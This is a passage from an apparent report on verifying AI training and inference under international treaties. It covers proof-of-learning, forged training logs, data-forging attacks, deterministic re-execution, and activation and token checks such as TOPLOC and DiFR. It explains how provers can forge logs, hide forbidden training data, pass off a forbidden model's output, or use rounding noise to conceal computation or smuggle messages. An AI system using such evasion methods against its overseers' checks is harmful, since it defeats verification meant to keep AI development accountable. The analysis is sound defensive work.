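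Leniency has a drawback too, because it lowers the chance of detecting cheating. In the example with 3,200 checks and 0.1 per cent misreporting, the chance of detection is 96 per cent if one failure counts as proof. It falls to 83 per cent if the parties overlook a single failure, and to 40 per cent if they overlook up to three. A prover that knows the allowance can plan its cheating to stay within it. Deterrence also depends on what happens after detection. If the verifier finds 95 per cent of violations but can get the accusation accepted in only a fifth of those cases, the p in the deterrence condition is 19 per cent.

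Repeating a failed check removes some of the doubt about why it failed. A stray bit flip will almost never recur, but a software bug or a falsified record will. Running the check again with independently written software on different hardware should expose most bugs. For failures still unexplained, the draft proposes that the parties agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure and investigation, which must end in a finding of technical error or malice. It also calls for tests before deployment to identify common false positives and their causes.

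The states would still have to decide who investigates an alarm. The prover would tend to blame a fault, while the verifier would gain from raising alarms because each further step of an investigation would show it more of the prover's records. A joint team would keep both in check but might never agree, and AI has no counterpart to the IAEA to decide between them. Some cryptographic protocols produce evidence of cheating that outsiders can check. That would help a state convince its allies, but only about the part of the system that the protocol covers.

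### What each kind of proof takes for granted

Sampling gives statistical soundness. The chance that a cheater escapes detection shrinks gradually as the verifier checks more. More computing power does not help a cheater who cannot change what it committed to or predict the sample.

A zero-knowledge proof gives cryptographic soundness, meaning that a false claim typically passes with a probability of around 2^−128 (about 3 in 10^39), provided that the prover cannot solve a particular mathematical problem. The probability has to be that small because the prover often produces the proof alone and can retry in private. A live check that exposes a cheating prover at the first failure can tolerate a much higher probability.

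Secure enclaves rely on a hardware chip to sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program and data it is running. There should be no false attestations while the signing keys stay secret and the chip works as designed. But anyone who extracts a key, as researchers have done with commercial chips, can sign as many false attestations as they like, so nobody can put a meaningful probability on an attestation being false.

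| Technique | What must hold | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments and Merkle trees | Nobody can find two files with the same hash | The prover commits to one file and later shows another |
| Zero-knowledge proofs from hash functions | As above, and the hashes behave like random numbers | The prover forges proofs |
| Zero-knowledge proofs from elliptic-curve pairings | Certain problems about elliptic curves are too hard to solve; in many schemes, somebody also destroyed a secret number used at set-up | The prover forges proofs |
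| Re-execution of random samples | The commitments hold, the sample is unpredictable and the checking computers work correctly | False segments escape the checks |
| Attestation | The chip maker guards its keys and does not help its own government; the chip and the signature scheme resist attack | The prover attests to programs it never ran |

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is believed to be very hard for ordinary computers. A pairing is an operation that lets a verifier check a multiplication between hidden numbers, which makes very short proofs possible. A large quantum computer could recover the hidden numbers, but no comparable quantum attack on hash functions is known.

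Rival states have particular reason to doubt the chip makers. According to the draft, they are unlikely to trust a commercial vendor to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch a malicious circuit after the chip is in use. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a device that, like the draft's design, needs no chip that both sides trust. A passive optical splitter lets the prover see and check every hash sent to the verifier without being able to alter it.

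### AI-assisted cryptanalysis in 2026

In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production.

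On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie much post-quantum cryptography (cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers). *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, describes the main result as a quantum algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly with problem size than experts had expected. Using it against current standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Knodel (2026) explains in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break a standardised scheme that uses it.

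In the next disclosure, AI companies reported discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography already in use. The NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other US bodies announced this on 2 December and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance lists several methods to remove but does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them.

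Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each company's researchers had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These flaws lie in the mathematics behind the methods and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not say which schemes are affected, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

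The assurance about NIST's standards is useful for verification, but narrow. One of the standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions. That is only mildly reassuring about commitments, because finding two files with the same hash would break a commitment but not necessarily SLH-DSA. The assurance does not cover pairing-based proofs, which fall outside those standards, though this is not evidence that they are weak.

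The secrecy also makes it harder for rival states to trust each other's proofs. Because the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, a Chinese verifier now has to assume that the US knows of flaws in some current cryptography, but it cannot tell which cryptography is affected. The verifier has good reason to reject an American proof that uses anything outside the cleared standards, and it cannot confirm that those standards are sound. The messages were confusing even within the US, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was.

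In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She received the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, and she co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. This argument is especially persuasive for treaties, because each state needs to see its own experts try and fail to break a scheme before relying on it. But careful disclosure can leave one state ahead of the other for months.

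CIRG recommends designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. A prover could, for example, commit to each file with two unrelated hash functions. To swap the file later, it would have to defeat both. This weakens secrecy a little, because a flaw in either function might reveal something about the file.

The damage from a broken scheme also depends on its purpose. In many pairing-based proofs, secrecy does not depend on the elliptic-curve problem, so a later break would allow new forgeries without exposing the secrets behind old proofs. Breaking an encryption scheme, however, would expose data that was encrypted earlier. Matishak and Martin report an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can. A verifier that received encrypted weights today could do the same.

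## Can a training log prove how a model was trained?

Random checks catch a cheat only if the verifier can recognise a false segment. The direct way to check a segment of a training run is to repeat it. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, trains on the data the prover says it used, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. It can start anywhere in the transcript because each training step depends only on the current state of the run, the batch of data and the settings.

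### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a protocol for disputes over ownership and outsourced training. The prover's log contains:

- the weights, saved every k steps
- a list of the data points in each batch
- a hash of those data points
- the settings for each step, such as the step size

The prover encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and can publish a timestamped signature. The verifier then does the following:

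1. It checks the starting weights. Training usually starts from random numbers drawn from a standard distribution, so a statistical test can compare the first checkpoint with the distribution that the prover named. If the run started from an existing model, the prover must supply a log for that model too.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. In each epoch (one pass through the dataset), it picks the Q largest movements.
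4. For each of these, it checks the data against the hashes, reruns the k steps and measures the distance between its own result and the logged checkpoint.
5. It rejects the log if any distance exceeds a threshold, δ.

The threshold is necessary because arithmetic on AI chips does not repeat exactly. It must be larger than the error of any honest rerun but well below the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. Jia and colleagues set the distance between independently trained models to 1 and measured the errors of honest reruns relative to it. They used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, and each run took 78,000 steps over 200 epochs.

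Rerunning a single step gave errors of about 0.001 for the first model and 0.002 for the second. Rerunning all of training gave errors of 0.96 and 0.82, so the final model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Small errors compound, so the verifier has to check short intervals one by one. The error still stayed well below 1 with a checkpoint saved about once an epoch, which many developers do anyway.

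Checking the largest movements first defends against splicing, in which a thief trains a fresh model briefly, jumps to the stolen weights and continues from there, so that only one interval in the log is false. A verifier that checked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump. But the jump is about as long as the distance between two unrelated models, far longer than any genuine training step, so a verifier that checks just the largest movement in each epoch will find it.

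### How forgers got past the check

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model. They supported this claim with experiments but left a central part of the argument as a conjecture. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed that the claim was false for the protocol as published.

Contrary to what had been assumed, someone who has only the final weights and the dataset can find data to fit invented checkpoints with little computation. Zhang and colleagues did this by changing the training images in ways invisible to the eye. Their forged logs often gave smaller errors than honest ones. The test of the starting weights also failed, because weights can pass a statistical test for randomness without having been chosen at random.

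| Training data | Model | Steps in the honest run | Length of successful forgeries, in steps | Rough cost of the shortest, relative to honest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 | 17 per cent |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,500 to 4,000 | 38 per cent |
| Ten classes of ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 18,000 | 3 per cent |

These figures are for the most efficient of the three attacks. Shorter forgeries failed the check, and longer ones took more computation than honest training. The last column is based on the assumption that computation rises in proportion to length. The attacks also worked when the forger's dataset had no images in common with the owner's.

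Fang, Jia and colleagues, members of the original group, replied in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They conceded that forgers could exploit the fixed threshold, the predictable choice of checks and the release of training data. But they pointed out that even the honest logs in the attack paper had errors about ten times smaller than those in their own logs, which suggested that the same machine had produced and checked them. They also objected that the forger had set the checkpoint spacing, which is for the verifier to decide. The attack failed on CIFAR-100 with a checkpoint every 10 steps instead of every 100. They proposed timestamping the log and releasing only hashes of the data.

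These objections count against one attack, but the protocol is still vulnerable because the group itself found two more. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, first attacked the assumption that one fixed threshold suits a whole run. Their forgery passed even when the verifier checked every interval. For each checkpoint, it takes about as much computation as one prediction by the model, whereas each honest training step takes about three times that. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, the forgery needs roughly a third of 1 per cent of the computation used in honest training.

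The other attack exploited the assumption that the largest movements represent the rest. A prover that knows the rule can influence which movements are largest to steer the verifier away from the false ones. This worked every time against a verifier that checked five movements per epoch. By Fang and colleagues' formula, the attack takes about a third as much computation as honest training if the log records every step. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this weakness and suggested adding some random checks. Random checks help against this attack but not against the previous one, which succeeds even if the verifier checks the entire log.

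### Why nobody can prove the protocol safe or unsafe

Fang and colleagues argue that current theory cannot settle whether such a log is secure, because the answer depends on three open problems.

A tightest possible threshold provably exists for each training step, but computing it would require an exact account of how hardware noise affects training, which nobody has. A verifier must also choose which steps to check. It can safely skip the rest only if the checked steps guarantee them, and nobody knows how to find such a set.

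The hardest problem is a forged log in which every step is genuine. The successful forgeries all contained false steps, which a better check might detect. But there may be many genuine training paths that end at the same weights, and somebody who already has those weights might find one with less computation than the original developer used. Recomputing every step would not expose such a log. Fang and colleagues tried to build one by reordering the data, inventing data and changing the update rule, and failed each time. In one test they computed the step that each training image would cause, and none of these steps brought a new model closer to the target. These failures are encouraging, but they do not prove that such a log is impossible to build. Fang and colleagues conclude that secure protocols will probably need more cryptography, in particular a commitment to the dataset.

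Unlike a thief, a state that trained the model itself already has a genuine path to the final weights. To hide that it used forbidden data, it needs a path to the same weights through different data.

### Can two datasets give the same checkpoints?

Two different data points can produce the same weight update, at least in a very small model. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts y as w times x. Its error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, so the gradient is (wx − y)x. At w = 1, the data points x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 3 both give a gradient of −2. With a step size of 0.1, both move the weight to exactly 1.2, so a verifier could not determine which one the prover used by rerunning the step.

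*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that if each of two datasets can exactly reproduce every checkpoint that training on the other would give, both can produce the same set of models. The paper is about companies that claim to have removed someone's data from a model, but the same problem arises when a state claims it never used certain data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how a dishonest model owner could exploit this by replacing a batch that contains illegal or sensitive material with a different one that leads to the next checkpoint within the verifier's tolerance. A looser tolerance allows more substitutes to pass.

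Exact substitution is much harder for large models, because a substitute batch for a model with 10^12 weights has to match 10^12 gradients at once. A forger must also know the weights before choosing the data. The two data points in the small example are interchangeable only at particular weights. At w = 1.5, the first would still raise the weight by 0.15, while the second would leave it unchanged.

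### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a harder problem than proof-of-learning, called proof-of-training-data. The prover must show which data produced the weights, and the check must withstand any computationally feasible attack, including one that uses more compute than the original training run. This suits a state much better than a standard based on how much compute forgery takes.

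Choi and colleagues' protocol derives a training run's random seed from the dataset. The seed then determines the starting weights and the order of the data, through public formulas that anyone can rerun. If the prover changes a single document, the seed changes, and so does every set of weights in the run. The prover therefore cannot tailor the data to the weights, because it does not know the weights until it has fixed the data. It could alter the dataset slightly and try again, but it would have to train the model each time to learn the resulting weights. Choi and colleagues give reasons to think that reaching a chosen set of final weights this way is infeasible, though they do not claim that the protocol is provably secure.

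The prover has to fix its data before the run begins, which is a serious restriction. In reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its training data during training, so the full dataset does not exist at the start. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the training behind scientific results, rejects any requirement to fix the training procedure in advance, because automated methods search for a good procedure during training.

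Choi and colleagues also address the weakness of a fixed threshold by comparing a rerun's error with the distance the weights moved in that segment, following a protocol from Fang and colleagues. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the weights moved by only 0.01. A rerun that goes in a completely wrong direction may still end within 0.1 of the logged checkpoint, but its error will be as large as the movement, so the relative test will reject it.

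Rerunning is expensive, so the verifier can afford it for only a few segments. For the others, Choi and colleagues use a cheaper test based on temporary overfitting: a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. They measure this as

M = average loss on held-out text − loss on the text in question

where loss is the size of the model's prediction error. If the transcript is honest, M for a given batch of data should jump at the checkpoint straight after that batch. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with 70 million and 1 billion weights. It was clearer in the larger Pythia model, and it appeared in most individual pieces of text, so a small sample from each segment is enough.

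The test can also put an upper bound on the share of declared data that the prover skipped. Suppose the verifier samples 100 documents from a segment and finds that 10 of them show a smaller jump in M than the median held-out document. About half of any skipped documents would fall below that median, so 20 skipped documents would be enough to account for all 10, and the prover skipped at most about 20 per cent. The gradual fading also helps detect splicing, because a checkpoint from another run lacks traces of the data that supposedly came just before it.

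Choi and colleagues report that their tests together caught every published attack on proof-of-learning, and that the heuristic detects even small omissions of declared data. The extra computation was as little as 1.3 per cent of that used in the original run. But even the larger Pythia model is a thousand times smaller than the 10^12-weight model in the opening example.

Added data is a bigger problem. The overfitting test checks only the documents on the prover's list, and these leave their usual traces even if the prover also trains on others. Liu and Sharma (2026) make this criticism in *Training Witnesses* and say that such methods have low detection rates for additions. Rerunning the right segment of training would expose the extra data, but a few thousand papers on enhancing viruses could fit into a single segment, which random reruns are unlikely to hit. Choi and colleagues accept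 that any efficient check will almost certainly miss a difference of a few data points. A treaty that bans training on a small body of dangerous material therefore cannot rely on this test. The test is more useful for a treaty that limits total computation, because exceeding such a limit by much takes a great deal of undeclared training.

### Proof-of-training without the data

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for a test based on theory instead of intuition, in response to the attacks on proof-of-learning. They point out that nobody had yet fixed the weakness in schemes that rely on retraining. They also slightly modified a known attack to break a newer scheme that used only statistical properties of the checkpoints.

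They describe a training record by its starting procedure, training algorithm, checkpoints and data. In a valid record, each checkpoint equals the previous one plus the computed update and noise within a fixed bound. They exclude attacks that existing checks catch and attacks that a realistic thief could not carry out. The remaining attacks either manipulate the training algorithm or fabricate the data. They prove that, for the first kind, the data and checkpoints share more information in an honest record than in a forged one. For the second kind, the fabricated data follow a different distribution from real data.

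Nobody can measure that shared information directly for something as large as a neural network, so the verifier uses a substitute that does not require the prover's data. It takes a stretch of the logged path and constructs artificial data that would lead a model along it. It then trains new models on the artificial data and tests them on real examples. Models learn much more from artificial data based on an honest path than from data based on a forged one. If several parties claim the model, the verifier accepts the one whose log produces the most accurate new models.

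In the paper's experiments, the scheme distinguished the owner from the attackers under every simulated attack, including those that had defeated earlier schemes. It worked better as models and datasets grew. This is the strongest of these protocols for settling an ownership dispute, but it is poorly suited to verifying a treaty. A state that reports on its own model has no rival claimant, so the verifier has nothing to compare the accuracy with. A state that leaves one forbidden dataset out of its transcript can also submit a training path that comes almost entirely from real training.

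### Transcripts at the scale of a treaty

All of these protocols start from a log that the prover chose to submit. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed starting from the chips instead. He assumed the prover was a covert adversary, possibly a government with skilled hackers, and aimed to detect any large training run that breaks the rules, declared or not.

In his design, firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights held in that chip's memory. The developer must keep a transcript of every training run. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips, and for each snapshot the developer must produce a hashed transcript of the run it came from. The two sides then verify together that retraining from this transcript would have produced the snapshot, and that no other valid transcript could have. A snapshot without a matching transcript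 is evidence of a hidden run. Chip-producing countries track every sale to stop states from keeping chips that inspectors never see.

The prover no longer decides which runs to account for. The snapshots also leave a physical record of when they were taken, so any transcript the prover invents later has to fit weights it can no longer change. But this holds only if nobody tampers with the firmware, and Shavit notes that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold may lack the necessary security features. He presents the design as a list of problems to solve, including how to make proof-of-learning strong enough for the matching step. Choi and colleagues say his paper defines this problem but doesn't solve it.

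### Lighter logs in 2026

Recent schemes try to reduce the resources needed to keep logs. Many use a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before, so that altering an old entry invalidates all later ones. A chain alone proves little about training, because a prover could write false entries from the beginning. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes such a ledger for training data and checkpoints, states that checking it establishes the integrity of the record but not that anybody performed the computation correctly.

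Liu and Sharma therefore combine a chain with random reruns. At each step, their system projects the weights onto fixed random directions and hashes the much smaller result, rather than saving the full weights. They prove that a change to the weights can leave this result unchanged only if it alters a large number of them, which makes the change easier to detect in a rerun. On a model with about 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. It can also check whether the declared run used a given document or left it out.

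Its weak point for treaty use is the program that signs the entries, which runs in disguised form on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. That may be reasonable for a public ranking of academic models, the use they built it for, but not for a government that can assign a team of specialists to reverse-engineer the program. Their formal proofs assume that a cryptographic proof system, which would be much slower, replaces the program.

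*SciCheck* saves storage in another way. The prover commits to each epoch's checkpoints with the root of a Merkle tree, then keeps only the segments that the verifier selects for checking. A statistical test that needs no checkpoints screens every submission first. The prover never has to store more than one epoch's checkpoints at a time, but an inspector cannot later check segments that the verifier did not select.

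### What the verifier gets to see

A transcript that survives these checks would support several claims at once. It lists the data and the settings, and the number of operations follows from the size of the model and the amount of data. The price is disclosure. Jia and colleagues let the prover withhold each batch until the verifier asks for it, and they give a formula for the share of the dataset that the verifier eventually sees:

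1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

where S is the number of steps in an epoch and E the number of epochs. In their own set-up, checking one single-step interval per epoch would reveal about 40 per cent of the pictures. With intervals of 100 steps, the verifier would see practically all of them, because it sees about a quarter of the dataset in each of 200 epochs. A language model that reads most of its data only once fares much better. Rerunning 300 of 100,000 segments would expose 0.3 per cent of the text.

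The weights are harder to protect. To rerun a segment, the verifier needs the full checkpoint from its start, and a checkpoint from late in the run is almost as good as the finished model. The verifier also has to check the last segment, because it links the transcript to the model in use, and rerunning that segment alone would reveal nearly everything the prover wants to keep secret.

Choi and colleagues assume a verifier that can see the data and weights and will keep them secure, and they leave confidentiality to future work. The method of Chang and colleagues still gives the verifier the checkpoints, though not the data. In Shavit's proposal the parties exchange hashes, but some computer still has to retrain with the real weights and data. If the prover controls that computer, the verifier has no reason to trust the result, and if the verifier controls it, the prover has to assume that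 the verifier keeps a copy of the weights and data.

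## Can a computation be checked by repeating part of it?

Proof-of-learning could be forged because it had to tolerate small differences between machines' results. If two machines that ran the same training step always produced identical numbers, the verifier could compare hashes and reject any difference.

### Why two machines disagree

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of an addition can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example:

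(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10^20. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives a more typical case. A computer that adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 and rounds the total to 16 bits gets about 23.391 in one order and 23.375 in another.

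A model's calculations consist largely of long sums, which AI chips split into parts and add up in parallel. The split depends on the kernel, which is the program that carries out one such operation on a chip. It also depends on the type of chip, because types differ in memory and number of processing units. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeat runs matched exactly on the same type of chip but diverged across types. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* adds that changing the number of chips, the way they divide the work or the version of a software library can also change the results.

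When a model answers users, repeated runs differ mainly because batch size varies. A server processes several users' requests together, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests affects how kernels split their sums. A tiny difference in the result can change one token, and every later token depends on it. The same question can therefore get a different answer when the server is busy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts, even though the model always chose its top-ranked token.

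### Making the results identical

Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute in 64 bits and round to 32 after each layer of the model. This removes most differences between chips, but a value almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers may round up on one chip and down on another. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The method gave identical weights on all three chip types when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning (further training) GPT-2, which has 117 million.

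The log gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom to change the model. If the auditor copies 20 rounding choices from the log, the trainer can pick from about a million slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues think this is too little freedom to plant a chosen back door, because every variant must still come from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

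A second approach fixes the order of additions within every sum. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, did this with a library called RepOps, which computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but always adds up the terms of each entry in the same order. They tested it on models with up to 8 billion weights, using 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time. *OPEN-1B* extended RepOps to an entire pretraining run of a model with about 1 billion weights, and anyone can reproduce any step exactly on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip or an Apple chip. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact reruns of 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, with each step taking roughly 9 to 13 per cent longer.

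For inference, developers have written batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests are processed together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a test in which 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model with these kernels gave identical output. Another option is integer arithmetic, in which the order of addition does not affect the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 106 billion weights, gave the same result in every layer whether it ran on one machine or several.

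The prover may not have to change its software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that ordinary inference software is already deterministic if the checker knows the conditions of the run, and reproduces its results exactly by emulating several types of NVIDIA chip in software. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) likewise reproduces an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This suits rival states because the verifier could check the work on processors it trusts. The prover would have to record details such as batch sizes, but would gain little from falsifying them, since the results would then fail to match.

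Exact results also eliminate unexplained rounding errors, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* warns a prover could use to conceal extra computation. The paper cites work on smuggling messages out in a model's answers.

### Refereed re-execution

Once honest machines always agree, a referee with little computing power can settle a dispute about a very large computation. Suppose a prover claims that 100,000 training steps on declared data produced its model, and a second party repeats the run and gets different weights. In the protocol of Arun and colleagues, they proceed as follows:

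1. Each party divides the run into 20 equal stretches and sends the referee a hash of its checkpoint at the end of each.
2. The referee finds the first hash that differs, which narrows the dispute to 5,000 steps.
3. Both parties rerun those steps and send 20 more hashes. Repeating this narrows the dispute to 250 steps, then 13, then one.
4. Each party lists every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs.
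5. If the parties disagree about which operation belongs there or what went into it, the referee can decide from the agreed model and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee runs that one operation itself.

The narrowing requires each party to repeat less than 6 per cent of the run. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

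Random sampling almost always misses a single false segment among 100,000, but this method finds it because the second party repeats the whole run. The main drawback is that the computation has to be done at least twice.

The guarantee holds only if at least one party executes the program honestly. If both report the same false result, the referee has no dispute to settle, and if they report different false results, the referee may accept one of them. Arun and colleagues worry that commercial providers might collude or rent the same data centre, but rival states are less likely to do so. The verifier wants to expose a false claim, and it gains nothing by inventing a discrepancy, because the referee would trace the error to the verifier's own computation.

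The difficulty, as with any rerun, is that the verifier ends up with the prover's data, code and finished model, and needs a comparable number of chips. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works on a closed model only with auditors to whom the trainer will show the weights. A neutral second party would hold the same secrets. Rival states can therefore supply an honest executor only if the second run takes place somewhere that neither can copy from, which requires inspection as well as computing.

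### Tolerating small differences

Other methods allow for some numerical noise and test whether a discrepancy is too large for that noise to explain. Most of them check inference, which is quick to repeat. Generating text is slow because the model produces one token at a time, but a checker that already has the text can process all of it at once.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. Rounding affects large activations less than small ones, so for every 32 tokens the provider records only the 128 largest values from the last layer, which fit into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes them and rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 differ in their exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) or if the remaining digits differ too much.

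In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 125 differed when the provider used another model, and at least 67 when it secretly added an instruction to praise tacos to the prompt. The method also detected 16-bit arithmetic used in place of 32-bit. It made no errors in any of these tests, which used models with 8 to 70 billion weights. However, Ong and colleagues set the thresholds after looking at the differences in their own honest runs, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence about other hardware. The detection of other models and altered prompts is more convincing because those runs differed by much more than the honest ones. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning and 8-bit arithmetic to be much harder to detect.

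*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that used this method. Untrusted computers generated text, and random checks with TOPLOC determined whether they were rewarded or penalised.

The most serious gap for a treaty is that the activations do not show which model wrote the text. A prover could have a forbidden model write an answer, then run the approved model over the finished text to get the correct activations, which TOPLOC would accept.

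Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Common inference software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a seed, so a checker with the same seed can repeat the choice. Suppose token A has a score of 5.0 and noise of 0.3, while token B has a score of 4.6 and noise of 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.5, so the software should choose B. Rounding might explain an occasional report of A, whose total is only 0.2 below B's, but it cannot explain a report of a token with a total of 1.1, which is 4.4 below.

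In tests of Token-DiFR, provider and checker agreed on more than 98 per cent of tokens. The method averages the shortfalls over many tokens. On models with 8 to 30 billion weights, it distinguished a copy quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the model's working memory had been compressed to 8 bits. A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and detected the 4-bit copy from two tokens. Like TOPLOC, however, it cannot show how the provider chose the text.

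Token-DiFR works best when the provider and checker use the same hardware and software. On mixed hardware, its standard score failed to detect the two smallest changes to the 30-billion-weight model, one of which was a slight increase in randomness. One honest software package produced so much noise that Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from their baseline. Two states would therefore have to agree in advance which set-ups count as honest.

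These tests allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. At two million checks a day, that would mean 20,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold would need more tokens per check, but a single forbidden answer can go unnoticed in a long batch of honest ones.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the user to check a provider's work without rerunning the model. The user hides three test tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt and compares their logits with a table prepared in advance. Noise in honest runs changed the logits by at most 10.9 in total, while 8-bit quantisation changed them by at least 3,499 and a single step of fine-tuning by at least 471. The provider must not be able to tell which tokens are the test, so the model must run on encrypted input, which is slow. The method also checks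 only the test tokens, so a provider that skipped one token of a 100-token prompt would escape detection 97 per cent of the time, though it would save almost no work.

Statistical tests can also check training. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and accepts differences within a limit set by experiment. If the adversary is a state, such a limit needs the same scrutiny as the tolerance in proof-of-learning.

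### Checking one random path

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the verifier checks only a tiny part of the computation. The prover first commits to the model's weights. For each answer, it then commits to all the activations with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks one number in the output at random and asks the prover to reveal it and the activations and weights that produced it. After checking that these give the right number, the verifier picks one of those activations at random and checks it in the same way, continuing back through the layers to the input.

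They compared this with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system, on Llama-2-7B:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's time | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 388.3 seconds |
| Verifier's time | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Size of proof | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

The prover works about 67,000 times faster, but the guarantee is much weaker. zkLLM's soundness depends on hard mathematical problems. The random path relies on what Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation, meaning that if two models give substantially different outputs, their activations also differ in enough places for a random path to reveal it. Their evidence for this comes from experiments, in which the original and chat versions of Llama-2-7B differed measurably in every layer, and about 3.5 million path checks detected every attempt to forge the chat model's activations.

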